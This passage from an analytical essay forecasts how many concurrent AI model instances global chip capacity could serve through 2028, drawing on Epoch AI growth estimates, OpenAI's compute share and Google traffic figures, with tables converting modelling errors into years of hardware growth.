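The lower figure for computing power suggests that 3.4-fold may already be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, after roughly sixfold in 2023. The total can grow faster than the additions only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents, so roughly 13 million of them were new that year. If the additions keep growing 2.5-fold per year, the total will grow 2.7-fold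 in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. NVIDIA had only just begun to ship Rubin, its next generation of chips, so the slower growth may partly reflect a lull between generations.

The next table projects growth from the 14 million streams that the 48,000 racks could run with 128,000 input tokens and no reuse. It keeps the model and workload fixed and assumes that newer chips add to this capacity at each of the three rates.

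| End of year | 2.6-fold per year | 3.4-fold | 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 million | 14 million | 14 million |
| 2026 | 37 million | 49 million | 66 million |
| 2027 | 97 million | 165 million | 300 million |
| 2028 | 250 million | 560 million | 1.4 billion |

The highest projection for the end of 2028 is 5.5 times the lowest, a range about as wide as the uncertainty over the throughput of a single rack today.

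A forecast for one company needs that company's growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold per year, because it tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025 and bought more efficient chips. OpenAI can't sustain that rate indefinitely. It had about 1.7 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and if its computing power grew fourfold per year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, it would need every AI chip in the world in under six years.

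Traffic is growing too, though perhaps less quickly than it was. By Pichai's figures, Google's total traffic rose 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and sevenfold in the next. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes him in October saying that developers and companies were sending nearly 32 billion tokens per minute through Google's model APIs, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That growth is well below the tenfold annual rate that Epoch AI inferred for demand in May, and close to the growth in serving capacity. The API figure leaves out Google's own products, so it isn't a direct test, but it weakens the case that demand will soon use all the idle capacity.

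### When the model, the context or the software changes

Because hardware capacity grows, an error in the estimate can be expressed in years. At 3.4-fold growth per year, capacity grows tenfold in about 1.9 years, so an estimate that is ten times too high gives a date 1.9 years too early for reaching a given number of copies. The same error equals 2.4 years at 2.6-fold growth and 1.5 years at 4.6-fold. The table converts other error factors to years at the 3.4-fold rate.

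| Change | Effect on streams | Years of hardware growth |
|---|---|---|
| Using the FLOP bound instead of Epoch AI's corrected estimate | 28 times too many | 2.7 |
| Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens, no reuse | 40 times fewer | 3.0 |
| Reusing 90% of the input at 128,000 tokens | about 4 times more | 1.1 |
| Serving a model with ten times the active parameters | about 10 times fewer | 1.9 |
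| Raising a rack from 72,000 to 400,000 tokens per second | 5.6 times more | 1.4 |

If AI workers read ten times as much as today's chatbots and run on a model ten times the size, those two changes could use up the capacity added by several years of chip purchases.

Model size is the hardest of these to project. If the active parameters of the best models doubled every year and arithmetic was the limit, a fleet growing 3.4-fold would run only 1.7 times as many copies of the best models. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) reports Pichai's view that the next generation of frontier models needs "much larger base models". But in the same quarter, Google's cost per response in AI Mode, its conversational search, fell to its lowest level since launch, even though the models behind it had improved. The number of streams a fleet runs on average can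 therefore rise quickly while the number of copies of the best model rises slowly, so a forecast has to specify which of the two it means.

Better software could raise throughput at most about ninefold, from 72,000 tokens per second to Epoch AI's ideal of 667,000, and a fleet can make that gain only once. Longer contexts don't leave more room for batching. Epoch AI calculates that with 25,000 input tokens and no reuse, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 streams per rack, compared with 870 for the standard request.

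Much faster growth is possible if the model can change while the level of ability stays fixed. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the level. Milkweed relies on a decline of this kind, citing a drop in the price of a million tokens at GPT-4's level from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. It calculates that if costs kept falling at least tenfold per year, chips that could have automated 1 percent of knowledge work in 2025 could automate all of it in 2027.

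These declines already include the effects of cheaper and faster chips, along with smaller models, better software and probably thinner profit margins. Multiplying them by the growth in computing power would count the improvement in chips twice. A forecaster can instead multiply the decline in cost by the growth in spending on hardware. The result applies only to work that some existing model can do. When a model is the first to reach a new level of ability, nobody has had time to make a smaller version, so the forecast has to start from that model's own size and throughput.
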